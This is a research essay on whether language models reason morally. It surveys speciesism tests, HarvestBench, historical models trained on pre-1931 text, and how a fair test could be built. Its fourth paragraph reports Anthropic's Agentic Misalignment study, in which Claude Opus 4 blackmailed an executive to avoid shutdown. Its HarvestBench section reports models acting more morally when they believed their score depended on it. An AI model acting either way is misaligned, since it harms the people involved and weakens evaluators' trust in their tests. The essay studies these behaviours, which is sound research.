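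*Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested 17 models on statements that discriminate against animals because of their species. On average, the models identified the statements as discriminatory 86% of the time, but even Llama 3.3, which labelled the most statements wrong, did so for only 52% of them. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, identified 47% as discriminatory and labelled 23% wrong. Most people eat meat, so a model that identifies these statements as discriminatory without labelling them wrong may still be predicting majority opinion quite well.

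*HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether a model will avoid killing an animal when the only way to do so is to give something up. The model controls an agent that makes deliveries and sometimes comes into contact with an animal. The instructions either say that the evaluation covers deliveries, teamwork and whether the agent can conduct itself as a moral agent, or don't mention morality. Mentioning morality greatly reduced the killing, but only in models that reasoned before acting. Two models that didn't reason killed animals at nearly every opportunity under both sets of instructions.

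The reasoning that the models wrote down is more revealing than the kill rates. In the passages that *HarvestBench* quotes from the moral version, the models started from what an evaluator would want to see and worked back to the animal. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, wrote that "a moral agent wouldn't deliberately harm an animal." None of them treated the animal as important in itself. They knew the rule and could apply it, and they applied it far more often when they thought it affected their score. (Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what produced an action, though here it fits the behaviour.)

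*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gave models control of the email in a simulated company. The model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and several models wrote that blackmail was unethical before going ahead with it. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the figure doesn't indicate how often models would do this in ordinary use. But the study does show that a model can produce the correct moral judgment and then act against it.

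Humans also act against their moral judgments. Someone can think that it is wrong to abandon a dog and abandon it anyway. But people usually feel some reluctance to do what they think is wrong, and it often stops them even when nobody is watching. To find out whether a model has any similar reluctance, researchers would have to vary what the model gives up, as Mao and colleagues did with the desert, and remove every hint that they were testing its morality.

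### A model that stops at 1930

Most language models were trained on text that contains today's moral opinions, so they can't show whether anyone could have reached those opinions by reasoning. A model trained only on older text could be used to test this. If it started with the moral views in that text and reasoned its way to later ones, that would be the best evidence so far for the rationalist view.

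In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed such models for a different purpose. He suggests training one on text from before 1600, for example, and testing whether it could discover Newton's laws. Instructing a modern model to pretend to be from the past doesn't work well. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that giving a modern model examples of period prose didn't produce a convincing period style. Further training on old text produced prose that fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

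Several groups have trained models from scratch on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest such model its makers knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was pretrained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931.

Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's and GPT-5.5's answers to 12 moral questions adapted from old opinion polls, on topics including contraception, capital punishment, abortion and women in high office. The two models gave opposing answers to ten of them. Talkie answered that spanking a misbehaving child is justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse", and that marriage between people of different races is "unsuccessful" because racial differences spoil its harmony. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) likewise reports that a model trained on Classical Chinese reproduces its sources'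 views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

The researchers chose their 12 questions because people disagree about them, so ten out of 12 doesn't estimate how much morality in general has changed. It is also unclear how well talkie represents the opinions of 1930. Its verdicts agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of eight questions, and random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. But the polls date from 1936 or later, and opinion may have changed since 1930. The people who wrote books and newspapers in 1930 also weren't a representative sample of the public.

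So a model's moral views depend heavily on whose writing it learned from. The contingency view predicts this, but so does rationalism, since a rationalist wouldn't expect a person to reach moral truth merely by absorbing the opinions of 1930. The two views disagree about what happens when the model starts to reason. Yakura and colleagues asked talkie for verdicts and reasons, but didn't ask it to reconsider them at length. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) recommends historical models for studying past values, and separately for distinguishing reasoning from memorisation, but doesn't combine the two into a test of moral reasoning.

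*ProgressGym* (2024) uses nine centuries of text and 18 historical models to set AI systems tasks such as following changes in human values and predicting the next ones. One of its methods is to extend the trend of earlier centuries. This is forecasting rather than moral reasoning, and although it could work for a while, it fails when a trend reverses. GPT-4o made this mistake with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American poll whose results came out after the model was trained. It predicted that Americans' views would keep becoming more liberal, but they became less liberal. The historical models in *ProgressGym* were also modern models given further training on old text, so they may have retained some knowledge of what happened later.

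### What a fair test would need

It is hard to keep later knowledge out of a model, even one trained from the start on old text. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany because the filter missed some later writing. Its makers also used two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, to help turn it into a chatbot, and they acknowledge that this affects its behaviour. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this process. For a test of moral reasoning, modern opinions about good answers would be a more serious contamination than a few later facts.

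The model would also need a way to get better at moral reasoning without learning which answers its trainers prefer. An obvious method is to let it judge its own arguments. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tried this with a modern model. Training made the model more decisive and consistent, but it also became readier to accept the user's framing of a problem and worse at identifying the morals of fables. It learned to argue for any ethical theory in the same confident tone. This resembles Dai's random walk, except that training made the model more confident in each step. This is a single experiment, and a fable can have more than one reasonable moral, but the results suggest that practice at arguing doesn't by itself lead to better conclusions.

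Talkie may not reason well enough for a negative result to be informative. Its makers showed a few example programs to similar models that had never seen one. The models solved some simple problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One model worked out how to decode a cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus. A model at that level might fail to criticise the racial opinions of 1930 because it can't follow a long argument on any subject.

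A positive result would also be difficult to interpret. By 1930, John Stuart Mill had argued for the equality of women and Bentham had asked whether animals can suffer, so a model could reach later views by giving more weight to minority views already in its training text. *ProgressGym* raises the related question of how new moral concepts could emerge, as opposed to existing ones growing stronger. One good test case is Bentham's essay arguing that the law shouldn't punish sex between men, which he wrote in about 1785 but which was not published until 1978. A model trained on his published work but not on this essay could try to derive its conclusion from the same principles.

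Later opinion also can't settle which moral conclusions are correct. Evans would test models on inventions that people know to be good, since we can check whether a helicopter flies. We can't check moral ideas this way, and some that seemed advanced in 1930 now seem terrible. Many educated people then supported eugenics, and many American states allowed compulsory sterilisation. Researchers should therefore include questions about such ideas, and record whether the model turns against eugenics as well as whether it comes to accept interracial marriage. They should also run it many times with the arguments in different orders, and run models from other traditions, such as the Chinese one. If models with such different starting points reached the same conclusions, chance or local custom would be a poor explanation.

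Yakura and colleagues suggest an experiment that would test the contingency view more directly, although they propose it mainly for studying how people respond to the models. They would take two copies of the 1930 model and continue training both on text up to 1950, one with the Second World War and one without it. If the copies came to differ about race or human rights, the war would be a likely reason. But nearly everything from those years mentions the war, so researchers couldn't create the second set of texts just by removing those mentions. Somebody would have to write the books and newspapers of a peaceful 1940s and decide what people in them thought about race.
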